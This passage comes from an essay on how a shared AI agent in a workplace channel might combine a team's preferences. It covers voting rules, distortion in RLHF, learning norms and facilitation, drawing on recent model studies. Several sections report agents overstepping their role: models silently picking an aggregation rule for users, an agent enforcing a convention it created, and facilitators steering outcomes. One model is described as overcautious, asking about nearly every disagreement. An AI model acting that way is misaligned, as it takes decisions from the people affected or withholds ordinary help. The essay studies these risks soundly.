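| Least misery, after Mara falsely reports 0 for B and C | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |

The additive rule and least misery give different weight to Deniz's dislike of written notes. Deniz rates the note at 3 and the weekly call at 5. Switching from the note to the call gives Deniz 2 more points and Mara 1 more, but the other four people lose 14 points between them. Someone who favors least misery would accept that loss because nobody ends up below 5. The loss seems too large for such an ordinary choice. Least misery makes more sense when an option would be very bad for someone, for example if one of the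 six were deaf and couldn't follow a call.

Least misery is also easy to exploit. If everyone answers honestly, it picks the weekly call. Mara can get the daily call instead by claiming that both alternatives are worth 0 to her, which leaves Tom with the option he likes least. Priya could do the same by reporting 0 for both kinds of call. Every option would then have a lowest rating of 0, so the rule could not choose among them.

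The same lie from Mara wouldn't change the result under the additive rule, because the written note would still win by 38 to 29. The note would win even if Mara and Deniz both rated the daily call 10 and the two alternatives 0. But with a smaller lead, it could lose. If Omar rated the note 4 instead of 8, it would win by 38 to 29 when everyone was honest, and those exaggerations would make the call win by 32 to 31. As Gibbard's theorem implies, adding up ratings doesn't remove the incentive to lie, although one person can usually do less damage than under least misery.

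Zhou and colleagues object to fixed rules for a different reason, arguing that real groups discuss, compromise and follow leaders, and that a formula captures none of this. Their system has language models play the members of a group and simulate the discussion. On two datasets, it predicted groups' choices at least 9.74% better than earlier methods on standard measures of ranking accuracy. That is useful for suggesting a film that a group will probably pick, but an agent that should count everyone equally has a different task. If groups usually give in to their most forceful member, an accurate simulation will predict the choice that member wants.

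### Comparing strength of feeling between people

All of these sums assume that a rating of 9 from Mara means as much as a 9 from Priya, which may not be true. If each point stands for more than 2.3 times as much feeling in Mara and Deniz as in the other four, the daily call has the highest total. The agent can't learn from the messages in the channel whether the right ratio is 1 or 3.

The two main rules need different kinds of comparison. Adding up ratings requires comparing people's gains and losses, so one person's step from 4 to 5 must be as large as another's. People who rate everything low don't change the result, because they lower every option's total equally. Under least misery, such people can change the result, because the agent has to compare the levels of their ratings with everyone else's. Suppose Mara and Deniz rate everything 3 points lower than colleagues who feel the same.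 Correcting for this raises the lowest rating for the written note to 6, while the lowest for the weekly call stays at 5 because it now comes from Priya, Tom and Omar, so least misery would pick the note.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng reports that many modern economists reject comparisons of utility between people, but argues in favor of making them. People compare strengths of feeling in everyday life, for example when someone gives up a window seat to a friend who gets carsick. It is unclear whether an agent can do this well enough from a few messages.

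One workaround is to rescale each person's scores so that their favorite option counts as 1 and their least favorite as 0. The written note then scores 4, the weekly call about 2.1 and the daily call 2, so the note still wins. But this treats a person who hardly cares as if they cared as much as anyone else, which partly defeats the purpose of measuring strength of feeling. In parts of their analysis, Fickinger and colleagues avoid the difficulty in a similar way, by assuming that everyone's payoffs add up to the same total.

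The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for summing. He started from utilities based on choices under risk. If Tom's ratings of 2, 5 and 9 are utilities of this type, he is indifferent between the weekly call and a gamble with a 3 in 7 chance of the written note and a 4 in 7 chance of the daily call. As Mongin (1994) summarizes Harsanyi's theorem, if each person and an impartial observer have such utilities, and the observer respects the preferences everyone shares, then the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant.

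Least misery can violate the condition about shared preferences. Suppose two colleagues can either flip a coin between their favorite options, which gives each an even chance of 10 or 0, or settle for a compromise worth 4 to each. Both prefer the coin flip because it is worth 5 on average. An observer who judges each possible result by its unhappiest member picks the compromise anyway, because the coin flip always leaves one colleague with 0.

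The theorem doesn't by itself make the weights equal. Harsanyi had a further argument for equal weights, which *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* sets out. An impartial person should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group, so they should pick the option with the highest average utility. Someone with a one in six chance of being each member of the invented team could expect a utility of 7.0 from the written note, 5.2 from the weekly call and 4.8 from the daily call.

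Amartya Sen and John Weymark raise the main objection. As *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2016) describes it, Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of utilities, but he never connected those utilities to well-being. Tom's 5 for the weekly call might be high because he dislikes gambling, even if he would get little out of the call. Greaves defends Harsanyi, partly by denying that "well-being" has a precise, separate meaning that the utilities could fail to match. Whoever is right, an agent in a channel has a more basic problem because it never offers Tom any gambles. The numbers it infers from his messages may therefore be neither utilities in Harsanyi's sense nor measures of his well-being.

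### How much is lost without strength of feeling

An agent that can't measure how strongly people feel might still learn which of two options each person prefers. Suppose it finds that four people prefer the written note to the daily call and two prefer the call. These preferences fit the team's actual ratings, and the note is much better by those ratings. But they would also fit a team in which four people rate the note at 6 and the call at 5, while the other two rate the call at 10 and the note at 0. The call would then total 40 and the note 24. An agent that followed the majority would still pick the note, even though the call's total rating was about 1.67 times as high.

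Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, call the worst possible ratio of this kind a method's distortion. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the idea to language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers at a time, and the developer fits one set of scores to all the choices as though a single person had made them. If the people disagree, the scores describe what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" user, and pleasing that user may not please the real ones on average.

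They assume that each person's choices are partly random. If someone likes one answer more than another by an amount *d* on a scale from 0 to 1, they choose it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ηd)), where a higher η means more consistent choices. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

**(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))**

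This is about 1.08 when η is 1, 2.5 when η is 5, and 5 when η is 10. More consistent choices make the worst case worse because inconsistency carries information about how strongly people feel. People who barely prefer one answer will choose the other almost half the time, while people with a strong preference rarely will. If everyone always picked the answer they liked even slightly better, mild and strong preferences would look identical.

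The proof uses a small minority that cares intensely about one answer and a large majority that slightly prefers every other answer. With the right group sizes, each comparison comes out at 50–50, so no amount of data can show which answer matters so much to the minority. In a workplace, one colleague might be unable to make a morning call because of the school run, while everyone else slightly prefers mornings.

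Methods differ in how close they come to this limit. With unlimited data and no other constraints, RLHF ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, which is a version of the Borda count. Its guaranteed distortion is higher than the limit, roughly twice as high or more when η is large. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that constraint the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, reaches the limit with or without that constraint.

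These results concern training, while current shared agents learn about a team mainly through context and memory. The point about missing information still applies, because a note such as "four people prefer written updates" leaves out how much they care. The results also describe worst cases for large populations whose members each give a single anonymous answer. An agent that works with the same six people every day can learn more from each of them, especially if it records who said what. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that, under certain assumptions, just two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how preferences are distributed and so to apply whichever rule one likes. It adds that the time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

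Sometimes the agent doesn't need a single answer for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two equally common types of user who prefer different responses, each valuing their preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed response, or any fixed mix of the two, is worth one-half on average, but a model that knows each user's type can give everyone a response worth 1. Their method learns from one comparison per person and limits the distortion for every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the group it served worst averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which used the same mix of responses for everyone.

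Giving each person their own version may be the best answer to disagreement for much of what a workplace agent produces. Priya can have a short summary and Deniz a long one, and nobody has to compare their feelings. This doesn't work for the daily call, since the agent can send Lena a transcript but can't hold a team meeting for two people. When the team needs one decision, the agent has to use some rule, and somebody has to be entitled to choose that rule. The section on the view that the agent should ask the team covers this.

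The agent in the invented team also has only the cues to go on. If it adds them up, the daily call wins by 13 to 2. If it counts each person once, the call still wins by 3 to 1, because Tom's polite thumbs-up counts as support and Lena and Omar don't count at all. Unless the agent has some way to allow for people who stay silent, it could sincerely follow the second view and still set up the option that scores lowest when everyone's wants are added up and leaves Tom worst off. Later evidence from recommender systems bears on this problem.

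## The view that the agent should learn the team's conventions

On the third view, an embedded agent should learn a team's conventions the way a new member does. Someone who joins the invented team as its seventh member will notice within a few weeks that decisions go in the main channel and that a second person reads every document before it goes to legal. They can learn this without finding out who likes it, and they won't ask the other six to rate three kinds of meeting from 0 to 10.

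Many researchers call such conventions social norms. An agent that learns them doesn't have to work out whether Mara's 9 means as much as Priya's. It also has less need to know what Lena and Omar privately want, because people enforce conventions in front of each other. And the team probably has a few dozen conventions, far fewer than the opinions its six members hold.

### Standards that fit a role

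In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) treat a preference as evidence of what matters to someone, not as the target for an AI system, because people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. They think developers already work this way without saying so. The people who compare answers during RLHF mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it, so their judgments describe a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

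A meeting's minute-taker has a role of this kind. If Priya objects to the daily call, a good minute-taker records her objection even if the other five would rather forget it. An agent that summarizes the channel could follow the same standard without calculating who would like the summary.

The standards people would agree on can differ from their existing conventions. A team might routinely talk over its junior members and mock anyone who complains, but nobody would propose that as a standard for the agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. They want standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject, and where no agreement exists, they would let an AI system follow one that people would hypothetically reach. In a team's channel, the agent would then be guessing again at what people will eventually decide, which OpenAI's Model Spec warns against.

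Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give more weight to the conventions a group already has. They reject the idea that people who disagree must share some hidden objective for the AI to discover. Societies hold together despite disagreements that no argument will remove, because people have accepted ways of handling conflict. By the same reasoning, Mara and Priya don't need to want the same thing, as long as both accept how the team settles such questions.

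### What a reaction is evidence of

Suppose Omar posts a long bug report in the main channel and Mara replies, "Please keep these in a thread." Leibo and colleagues call this a sanction, meaning something people say or do that conveys social approval or disapproval. Mara addressed Omar, but everyone who read the exchange learned where bug reports go. On the third view, the agent should learn this too, treating Mara's reply as evidence of what the team enforces rather than of her own feelings about threads.

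This changes how the agent should interpret the cues in the invented team. Tom's polite thumbs-up for the daily call may be good evidence of a convention that people support Mara's proposals in public, even though it misled the agent about what Tom wants. Deniz's nine cues are evidence that Deniz is keen, but they are weak evidence of what the group expects unless other people back them up.

Nobody rebuked Priya for twice asking for a written note, which suggests that the team has no settled convention about updates. This is a serious gap in the third view, because conventions can guide the agent in matters the team has already settled, but here the agent has to set up something new. It could adapt a similar practice, such as how the team handled updates on its last project. Otherwise it has to follow Mara, combine what people want, or ask.

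The agent also has to know what counts as approval. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), people learn this from their surroundings. A thumbs-up can be warm in one team and a curt way to end a discussion in another.

Regular behavior isn't enough to establish a convention either. If all six people post at nine because that is when they start work, the others may not mind when Lena posts at noon. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), which studies societies of simulated language-model agents, argues that researchers need to observe expectations as well as behavior. For a workplace agent, the useful evidence is how the team reacts when somebody does things differently.

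### How an agent could infer a rule

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a model that infers rules from behavior alone. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, each with a low probability. It assumes that everyone else pursues their own goals while complying with a shared set of rules. Each time somebody acts, the learner works out how likely that action would be if a given rule were in force, and updates its belief in the rule:

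**P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule)**

Here P(rule) is the learner's belief before it sees the action, P(rule | action) is its belief afterwards, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner follows a rule once it is confident enough that the rule exists.

The most informative actions are those that seem to go against a person's own interests. Suppose the agent initially gives a 10% chance that the team expects everyone to attend a certain call. Priya dislikes calls, so the agent thinks she would attend 30% of the time if attendance were optional and 90% of the time if the team expected it. After she attends four times in a row, the agent's estimate that the team expects attendance rises to 90%. Deniz likes calls, so the agent might think he would attend 90% of the time if attendance were optional and 95% if the team expected it. If he attends four times in a row, the estimate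 rises only from 10% to 12%.

So the method still relies partly on knowing people's preferences. It works in the simulation because the learner knows that everyone wants apples. An agent that knows nothing about Priya's preferences can't tell that she gives anything up by attending. If it does know them, the evidence that the convention exists is also evidence that she would rather not follow it, and an agent that records only the convention loses that information about her.

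In the experiment, simulated characters collected apples beside a river that got dirty unless somebody cleaned it. Three experienced characters followed up to five rules. One banned them from taking apples in another character's territory, and another required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched and took part for 300 steps, choosing among 68 candidate rules. When all five rules were in force, it had learned 83% of them by the end, on average, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. That share had been 47% a quarter of the way through, so with more observation the newcomer adopted more false rules as well as more real ones.

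Some of the false rules were near-duplicates of real ones, which is fairly harmless. Others came from mistaking circumstances for prohibitions. The river never became very dirty because the cleaners did their job, and the newcomer concluded that nobody was allowed to move when pollution exceeded 55%. If nobody posts on Friday afternoons because the team works a short week, a workplace agent could likewise conclude that posting then is forbidden. The newcomer also underestimated a real rule. A farmer was supposed to pay the cleaner in apples but often couldn't catch up with the cleaner, and the newcomer's confidence that this rule existed averaged only 0.4.

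These characters never praised or punished each other. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier simulation in which disapproval was the main evidence. Characters could zap one another with a beam, and all of them could see who had zapped whom and in what circumstances. Each character used these records to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict whether the group would disapprove of a given behavior. The character then received a small bonus for zapping when the classifier predicted disapproval and a penalty for zapping when it didn't.

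When a character was close enough to zap another and didn't, the researchers counted this as approval. That makes sense in a simulation where zapping is easy, but in a team's channel, the same rule would count every silence from Lena and Omar as approval of whatever is going on.

### How well language models learn conventions

Recent language models can follow an unfamiliar rule much better than they can discover it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated cafés, shops and other settings with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as a zone nobody may enter or a queue that has to form an L. A red X appeared over anyone who broke it. After 200 steps of learning, the model had to finish a simple errand without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score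 rose to 90.7%. Human participants reached 88.0%, but that figure uses the best performance for each rule, so an average person would probably do worse.

The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others penalized, and almost nothing from watching people comply. GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw other characters break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but abandoned the rule only when it received a penalty itself. Fine-tuning a small model on related tasks raised its score from 0% to 13.7% but barely improved its ability to learn from others.

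A workplace agent that learns mainly from being corrected will learn the conventions that people take the trouble to enforce. If those people are Mara and Deniz, it will treat what they enforce as what the whole team expects.

The results for group chats look better. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put models into simulated chats whose other members, also played by a language model, shared an unstated convention. In one chat, friends respond to bad exam results with dark jokes, and sympathy is out of place. The others sanctioned violations with remarks, mockery or silence. Claude Opus 4.7 apologized, changed its tone or otherwise backed down in 84.3% of the episodes in which the group sanctioned it. The weakest of the six models did so in 57.6%.

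The six models responded least to mockery, backing down after 61.4% of mocking responses compared with 80.4% of direct complaints. An agent may therefore not change its behavior after a sarcastic remark like "another call, great". The models also tended toward informal address. They complied 99.3% of the time when a group expected it, but only 64.3% of the time when a group expected formal address. An agent with this tendency might make a formal team's channel more casual without being asked.

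An apology counts as backing down, so a model could do well in the chats without understanding what it did wrong. Both benchmarks also tested one rule at a time, with a right answer fixed in advance. On a real team, Deniz might object to long messages while Priya objects to short ones. Neither benchmark measures whether a model would notice that this team has no convention about length.

### When people follow a convention that most of them reject

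The main objection to the third view is that an agent can identify a convention correctly and still be badly wrong about what people think of it. Suppose the invented team has held its daily call for a month. All six attend, and when Omar missed one, Deniz asked where he had been. The call is now a convention, but four of the six would much rather have a written note.

They may not know this about each other. Tom sees Lena and Omar attend without complaint and assumes they like the call, and they assume the same about him. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a convention but each mistakes the others' compliance for agreement.

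In the classic study, *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, Prentice and Miller (1993) asked 132 Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated their own comfort at about 5.3 on average and the average student's at about 7.0. Both figures describe the same population, so if the students reported their own feelings accurately, they overestimated each other's comfort on average.

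Some of them may have wanted to look sensible on a questionnaire, which would exaggerate the gap. But the mistaken belief seems to have had consequences. When Prentice and Miller followed students over time, the men's attitudes moved toward what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while the women's didn't. Students who felt out of step with the others also tended to feel more alienated from the university, although the difference was largely imagined.

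In *I Want to but I Won't*, Miyajima and Yamaguchi (2017) found something similar among male employees in Japan, where few fathers took paternity leave although many men wanted to. They surveyed 299 men in their twenties to forties, then repeated the study with 425. The men overestimated how negative other men were about paternity leave. Among those who viewed it favorably, men who thought others disapproved were less willing to take it than men who thought others agreed with them, but wanted it just as much. An agent that watched who took leave would have learned the convention accurately but misjudged what the men wanted.

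Participants in these studies answered questions about other students or other men their age, not about five close colleagues. People in a small team know each other better, so they may misjudge each other less. But they also have more reason to be careful about what they say, as a later section explains.

### Coordination and the difficulty of changing a convention

Supporters of the third view can answer that conventions are useful even when few people love them. Hardly anyone cares much how to write the date in a file name, but everyone benefits if the whole team writes it the same way. A daily call that most people find tedious still lets everyone hear the news at the same time.

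Some experimental evidence supports this view. In the apple simulation, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that the characters collected more in total when the experienced ones followed all five rules than when they followed none. The characters that learned from zapping also did better on average than those without the classifier, even after subtracting losses from punishment.

But these comparisons are between having conventions and having none, or at least weaker ones, so they don't show that a group ends up with a good convention. In one game that Vinitsky and colleagues used, berries grew faster if everyone planted the same color. Half the characters liked red berries best and half liked green. Some groups nevertheless settled on blue, which nobody preferred, because a few characters happened to plant blue early and the others learned to punish planting any other color. When Oldenburg and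 Zhi-Xuan let three newcomers develop rules from scratch, the newcomers agreed on a shared set, but many of the rules served no purpose.

The same thing can happen in the invented team. Suppose using the same method as everyone else is worth 8 points to each person, on top of their rating for the method itself. If Tom alone switches from the call to written notes, he gains 7 points from using a method he rates higher but loses the 8 points for matching the others. Priya, Lena and Omar would also lose by switching alone. If all six switched together, each would keep the 8 points and the team's total would rise by 13, although Mara and Deniz would each be 5 points worse off.

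Coordination is therefore a reason to have some convention, but it doesn't favor the call over the note. An existing convention does have one advantage, since changing it takes effort and causes confusion for a while. That is usually enough reason to keep a date format, but a much weaker reason to keep a call that takes up everyone's time every day.

An agent could also make the convention harder to change. Leibo and colleagues argue that an individual can't change a norm alone, and that each sanction people observe makes them more likely to comply with the norm and to enforce it. They mainly describe norms among strangers and allow individuals more influence among friends, so a team of six probably falls in between. If the agent reminds everyone of the call each morning and asks Omar why he missed it, it adds to the pressure on him. Colleagues sometimes forget to enforce a convention, which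 gives it a chance to fade, but the agent will keep enforcing it until somebody changes its notes.

The agent may even be responsible for the convention it enforces. It set up the daily call based on a lopsided set of cues. A month later, it sees six people attending and concludes that this is how the team does things, but they attend partly because of its own earlier guess.

Leibo and colleagues also describe how such conventions can collapse. Many people may be unhappy but say nothing because they think objecting is too risky. Once they see that the risk has fallen, they can change quickly, and each person who does so makes it easier for the next. An agent could at least avoid hindering this change by following conventions without enforcing them, unless someone with the authority to do so has asked it to enforce them.

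The agent could also be careful about how it describes the team's conventions. Leibo and colleagues suggest disclosing when an AI system is designed to track a workplace's culture, and channel memory that anyone can inspect is an easy way to do this. A note saying "The team prefers a daily call" would falsely imply that Tom, Lena and Omar are in the minority. "The team holds a daily call, which Mara proposed; Priya asked for a written note" is accurate, and it shows the three of them that at least one colleague agrees with them.

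## The view that the agent should ask the team

On each of the other three views, the agent has to guess what Mara meant by a thumbs-up, how much Lena dislikes calls, or whether the team has a convention about updates. It could avoid much of this guessing by asking. A message such as "Some of you want a daily call and some want a written note. How should we settle this?" takes seconds to write. The answers may include things the agent couldn't learn by watching, such as Mara's story about a problem that sat unread for two days.

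Supporters of the fourth view think the agent should ask even if it already knew everyone's ratings. It would still have to choose between adding the ratings up, which favors the written note, and protecting the unhappiest person, which favors the weekly call. That choice depends on how far four people should give way to two, which can't be determined from the ratings. The six team members have the best claim to decide it because they have to live with the result. If the agent picks an option without asking, it makes the choice for them, and they may never know it was made.

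### Who chooses the rule

Language models usually do pick without saying so. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. Half of the 2,000 sets of ratings were random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The other half came from pairs of people in MovieLens, a database of film ratings, who had rated the same five films. In 1,200 of the sets, the additive rule and least misery picked different options. In one of these, the two people rated option C at 1 and 9, and both rated option D at 4. The additive rule favors C over D because its total is higher, 10 against 8, while least misery favors D because its lowest rating is 4, against 1 for C.

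Each model received every set with three different instructions, which produced 18,000 responses. One instruction did not specify who should decide how to combine the ratings. In another, the user kept that decision and told the model to consult them if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the third, the user let the model choose an approach and asked it to explain briefly.

When nobody had said who decides, GPT-5.6 Sol committed to one option in 93.3% of the cases where the rules disagreed, Qwen in 96.1% and Claude in 97.9%. When the user kept the decision, GPT-5.6 Sol committed once in 1,200 cases and the other two never did. Almost every response instead described which option each approach would favor and asked the user which approach to take. When the user delegated the decision, all three models committed every time.

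The near-zero figures show only that models can follow an instruction to consult people. The first set of figures suggests that, without that instruction, models mostly don't identify when they should consult someone.

The models still usually made a recommendation when the choice was obvious. When both people had the same favorite, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended it every time, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 82.8%. When the two people had different favorites but both rules picked the same option, Claude made a recommendation in 65.3% of cases, Qwen in 20.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1.0%. This caution is defensible, because other reasonable rules might have picked a different option. But an agent as cautious as GPT-5.6 Sol would ask the team about nearly every disagreement.

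A team that delegates the decision won't necessarily know what it will get. The table shows the share of committed choices that matched the additive rule in cases where it and the least-misery rule led to different choices. Nearly all the others matched the least-misery rule.

| Model | Random ratings, nobody said who decides | Random ratings, user delegates | Film ratings, nobody said who decides | Film ratings, user delegates |
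|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Claude protected the less satisfied person more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or Qwen did. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always chose the highest total with random ratings, but did so only slightly more than half the time with films. All three models applied both rules without error in 1,500 trials when Du named the rule, so lack of skill doesn't explain these differences. No model had a settled policy either. When Du ran an identical prompt a second time, the choice changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.0% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. A team that lets its agent choose could get a written note or a weekly call from the same ratings, depending on the run.

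Du's models had explicit ratings from two people, on a common scale, in a single exchange. An agent in a channel has to infer preferences from cues, so it may not notice that there is a disagreement to report. In the invented team, most of the cues it sees favor the daily call. The agent also has to work out whom to ask. In one example in Du's paper, the ratings belong to "You" and "Other", so the model asked only one of the two people affected. An agent that did this in a channel would ask whoever was writing to it, often Deniz.

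Asking all six people to choose a rule wouldn't remove self-interest either. If they know which option each rule would pick, Priya, Tom, Lena and Omar have a reason to favor adding, and Mara and Deniz have a reason to favor least misery. They would probably choose more impartially if the agent asked before anyone knew the ratings. Somebody must also decide how to count their answers. A company can stop this regress only by giving someone the authority to make the final decision, so the fourth view still depends partly on the first.

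In *MAP*, Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025) built a system that collects people's preferences and schedules, drafts a plan, shows users the conflicts between preferences and its proposed resolutions, and revises the plan after their feedback. Twelve people tried it on tasks such as assigning meeting rooms. Ten thought that finding and resolving conflicts was a suitable job for AI, mainly because people find it tiring. But one complained that the system sometimes favored their preferences over a roommate's and sometimes did the opposite, and others wanted to check which preferences it had taken into account. The people in conflict were invented, so the study provides little evidence about how colleagues would react to an agent that announces they disagree.

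### Experiments with AI facilitators

A question to the team may start a discussion, and the agent may then have to help run it. Three large experiments tested language models in that role.

Two of these studies used a hidden-profile task, in which each member of a group receives different facts and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event in a ten-minute text chat. Each group had either no help, a one-time reminder to share information, an untrained human facilitator, or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose a job candidate. Each group had either no help, a private assistant for each member, or one assistant that wrote to everyone,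 which the researchers compare to Claude Tag. The assistants ran on GPT-5 and could summarize, prompt quiet members or argue against an early consensus, but they weren't told which candidate was best.

The third experiment dealt with values more than facts. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. Discussions lasted up to five minutes. One study compared three models as facilitators, and a larger one compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitation.

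Facilitators brought out more information. In the study by Alsobay and colleagues, groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without help, and every member contributed a new fact in 61% of groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of groups without help. In the hiring task, groups without help revealed an average of 1.7 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.9 for groups with private assistants and 2.3 for groups with a shared one. Only the increase with the shared assistant was statistically significant.

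More information didn't reliably lead to better decisions. In the city task, groups with GPT-4o chose the best city 23% of the time and unaided groups 31%, a difference that could be due to chance. But in the hiring task, the share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5% with either kind of assistant. Better timing may explain part of this, since Córdova and colleagues had a model judge after each new message whether stepping in would help. The hiring task may also have been easier, because its participants began with facts that pointed to different candidates, while everyone in the city task began with facts that pointed to the same wrong city.

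The effect on agreement was also mixed. In the hiring task, groups with an assistant sent roughly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate and voted unanimously more often, although they could also earn a cash bonus by agreeing on the right one. Facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement about charities, where groups already agreed closely after an unaided discussion and had little room for improvement.

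The facilitators in the charity study changed where some of the money went. Donations to the Global Fund for Women were 5.5 percentage points lower with one style of facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the other. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them in summaries. An agent that summarizes a debate about calls and notes could similarly help whichever proposal it restates most clearly.

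Participants liked facilitation even when it achieved little. In the charity study, most preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But they split the conversation about as unequally as before and wrote slightly fewer messages. They rated how well they felt heard at 4.4 out of 5 with either style of facilitator and 4.5 without one. A team's satisfaction with its agent is therefore poor evidence that the agent has heard everyone. In the hiring task, participants rated the shared assistant above the private ones on seven of eight measures, and some disliked the idea of each member getting different messages.

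Participants in the hidden-profile tasks were strangers looking for a correct answer. Their task resembles one part of the invented team's problem, because a facilitator might bring out Mara's story about the unread update and change how the others see the call. But if Priya prefers writing and Deniz prefers talking, no missing fact will settle their disagreement. The charity task is closer to that situation, and facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement there.

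### Giving silence and dissent an agreed meaning

Some organizations that work mostly in writing have rules for interpreting silence and objections. An embedded agent could borrow them.

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, uses a procedure called lazy consensus. Someone announces a plan and a deadline, and the plan goes ahead if nobody objects by then. The foundation describes this as an announcement that "silence gives assent". An embedded agent could write, "I'll set up a daily call from Monday unless someone objects by Thursday."

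This procedure is much better than treating any silence as approval, because everyone knows in advance what silence will mean and how long they have. But silence still only gives the agent permission to go ahead, without showing that everyone agrees. Lena may stay silent because she missed the message or doesn't want to oppose Mara, and she'll still get a daily call. An Apache Software Foundation guide for new projects lists misreading silence as agreement among common mistakes, because silence can hide confusion or apathy, and recommends actively inviting feedback. After the deadline, the agent should record only that nobody objected to the call.

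Apache projects also let members express mild dissent by voting with fractions between -1 and +1 on some questions. A vote of -0.9 means that someone really dislikes an idea but won't stand in the way, and -0 means that they would rather not do it. This would suit Tom, who may not want to block Mara's proposal but has so far been able to answer it only with a thumbs-up. A full -1 on a code change is a veto that nobody can override, but the voter has to give a technical reason for it.

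Working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, decide by rough consensus rather than majority vote. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) explains that the chair looks for objections and checks whether the group has answered them. Resnick recommends asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" because asking whether everyone is happy with a proposal invites complaints about taste. If someone can't live with it, the chair asks why. The group may then change the plan, or decide after honest consideration that the problem is worth accepting. If the objector still disagrees, the chair can declare rough consensus but has to explain why, and the objector can appeal.

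The number of people on each side matters little in this procedure. If a hundred people support a standard and five point out that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until somebody deals with the congestion. A hundred newcomers who repeat an objection the group has already answered don't block consensus. Under this procedure, Deniz's nine cues count only as much as the reasons in them. Resnick also warns against mistaking surrender for agreement. A person who gives up and tells the others to do what they want still has an unanswered objection, and Tom's polite thumbs-up may be an example.

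Rough consensus suits engineering problems, where some options don't work. But all six people on the invented team could probably live with any of the three options. Mara could work with written notes, and Tom could sit through a call. Resnick's question would therefore rule out an option only if someone had a serious difficulty with it, such as the school run. It would be a good first question, but the team would still need a vote or a decision from Mara.

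It is also unclear whether an agent should act as the chair. Deciding that the group has answered an objection takes judgment, and a mistaken chair can silence a minority while appearing to follow the rules. The agent could instead keep a list of unanswered objections and leave that decision to a person.

### Public questions and private votes

Both procedures rely on people speaking up where others can see them. In a main-channel poll, Tom would have to contradict Mara in front of her, which people often avoid for reasons covered in a later section. Resnick describes the same problem in rooms full of engineers, where a chair may gauge opinion by asking people to hum for or against a proposal, and some hum along with the crowd. A poll can also discourage people in the minority from raising concerns once they see how large the majority is. Resnick therefore wants polls used to start discussions,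 not end them.

Calling on quiet people individually has drawbacks too. GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants appreciated being prompted, but one felt pressured and singled out. If the agent wrote "Omar, we haven't heard from you" below Mara's proposal, Omar might well reply that a call is fine.

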